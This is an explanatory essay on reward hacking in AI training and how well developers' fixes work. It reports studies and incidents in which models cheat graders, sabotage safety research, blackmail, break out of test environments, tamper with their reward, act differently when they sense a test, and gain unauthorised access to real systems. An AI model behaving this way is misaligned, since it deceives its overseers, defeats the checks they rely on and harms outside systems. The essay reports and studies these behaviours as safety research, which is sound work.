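Pope would expect the history of software security to reveal little about such faults, because nothing in training tries to defeat a correction. Developers have since found and corrected cheating and deception in several models, and the results test his claim.

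### How learning to cheat changed other behaviour

Developers often train models on programming tasks that an automatic *grader* scores. A task and its grader make up a *training environment*. If the grader has a loophole, the model can earn the reward without solving the task.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that misbehaviour rose sharply in all the study's tests just as the model learned to cheat. The model sabotaged safety research and cooperated with hackers, although nobody had trained it to do either.

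The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

Changing the prompt during the original training worked better. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on this task. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests that models already associate cheating with misalignment, so learning to cheat also brings out misalignment unless the prompt gives the cheating a different meaning.

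Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Models told that cheating was "considered aligned behavior in this case" also cheated, but otherwise scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team's replication found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so developers can't yet rely on them.

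Researchers also tried teaching a model in advance that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 artificial documents, so that later training would not need a special prompt. The model defended the idea when questioned and in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37–0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25–0.36. The model's statements about cheating poorly predicted how further training would change it.

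### Treating the symptom or the cause

Neither method fixed the underlying cause, which was the loophole in the grader. The chat-based training treated a symptom, and only in the setting it covered. Inoculation prompting stopped the cheating from spreading, but the model still cheated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an attempt to remove such loopholes from the company's own training. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier snapshot. In April, they stopped all changes to the training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for loopholes or other faults.

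Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments, in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour, though this model had far more exposure to them than a normal one.

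Removing the cause resembled software patching. Each environment had its own faults, and by spring Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Schell's complaint that defenders must find every hole applies here too.

Pope is right that training has no malicious intent, but as his critics reply, it still searches for whatever scores well. That search continues after a grader is repaired, even though the repair doesn't provoke anyone into looking for a way around it, and a more capable model searches better. Anthropic has found that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise argues that the problem is more than a collection of local bugs, because large models can reason about how they are being evaluated.

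### When one shortcut closes

Instructions not to cheat have had a mixed effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating involved less searching for published solutions and more probing of the systems that ran the test.

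Attackers made a similar move when non-executable memory stopped them from running injected code. They studied the defence and deliberately switched to reusing the program's own instructions. A model can switch from a blocked shortcut to another simply because it is looking for any way to finish its task. Even so, the prompt removed about three-quarters of the cheating, which is more than one would expect if the model behaved purely like an attacker.

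Pope's calculation that three models would rarely all go wrong together assumed their failures were independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this for agents that can see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Vaid studied teammates, not models that check one another, and developers might avoid much of this effect by keeping the checkers separate.

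### Training selects whatever passes

A programmer can test the length check in the C program from earlier by entering a 200-character name. The test doesn't change the program. The program can't start rejecting long names only during tests unless someone writes code to make it do so.

Training changes a model's weights in whatever direction raises its score, and more than one disposition may earn the same score. Suppose a grader rewards honesty. A model that is honest because its developer wants honesty gets full marks, and so does one that is honest because the grader rewards it. Since their scores are equal, training doesn't favor the first. The two models behave differently only when the grader makes a mistake or they believe that nobody is grading them.

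Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at improving its abilities. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

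| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader preferred. The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader than to its developer, though they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because these snapshots had no safety training. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

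Anthropic's correction for blackmail also shows that when training resembles the test, a good result can be a poor measure of how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios similar to the blackmail test. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from those scenarios.

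### Training models not to deceive

In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train deception out of the model o3 by teaching it to reason about written principles against deception before it acted. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%.

This looks very successful as a patch, but some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use, because o3 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and the researchers found evidence that it behaved better when it did. Højmark and colleagues add that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training, as one would expect if it had partly learned what graders reward.

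A small experiment on a newer model raises the same concern about cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a test on which two Claude models often cheated, telling them that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line may also have reminded the models to follow the rules. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that had real flaws, so its good results on tests that are easier to recognise as tests may be misleading.

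In Anthropic's own audits, recognising a test often affected what its models did. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a judge model connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The rate was 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026), who cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

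### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on the same tests, which cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The rates in the table come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal, and, for Claude and Grok, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
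|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The models that cheat least are among the most capable available, so capable agents don't have to cheat often. Cheating rates also vary nearly eightfold among Google's models alone, which suggests that what developers do affects the rates a great deal.

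The table cannot show what causes a low rate. These are finished products that differ in size, training data and much else, so a low rate could come from repaired environments, from training against similar traps, or from recognising the tests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on the exact questions but not on similar ones. Comparing two versions of one model, trained identically except for a single correction, would give much better evidence about training.

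Averages can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. Rankings depend on the test too. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same rate, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on the benchmark peralice used.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes that view of Gray Swan's results. The November 2025 study supports it for models that learn to cheat without a special prompt. But a model trained with such a prompt, a method called inoculation prompting, may cheat just as often without the wider misbehaviour, so a cheating rate alone cannot show how dangerous a model is.

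### Good behaviour can spread too

Generalisation also helps the developer, because a correction may improve a model's behaviour in situations the developer never considered. Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none of which resembled the tests. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions to ordinary chat training, and the model's behaviour in agent tests improved slightly faster even though it never needed the tools during training.

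Corrections of this kind may also come to require little human effort. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on other models without human direction. It found improvements for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on, including deception and breaches of privacy, with no loss in the abilities Anthropic measured. But an automated researcher that chooses methods by their benchmark scores may improve the scores without improving behaviour more generally. Anthropic acknowledges that such benchmarks are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and it did not test whether the gains would last after extensive training on other tasks.

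This is the best support for Pope's view, because he expects models to extend good behaviour sensibly from limited examples. No software patch has this advantage. But nobody can list in advance the situations that a correction to a model will affect.

Anthropic met that problem in July 2026, when it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. By then, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test, according to Kutasov and colleagues. In the three incidents, the models were taking cybersecurity tests that they had been told were simulated, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the models may have reasoned away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

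The company's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for it, including a misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. If developers also train models on exercises like this, they will need different tests to tell whether a model has become more careful or has only learned to recognise the exercise.
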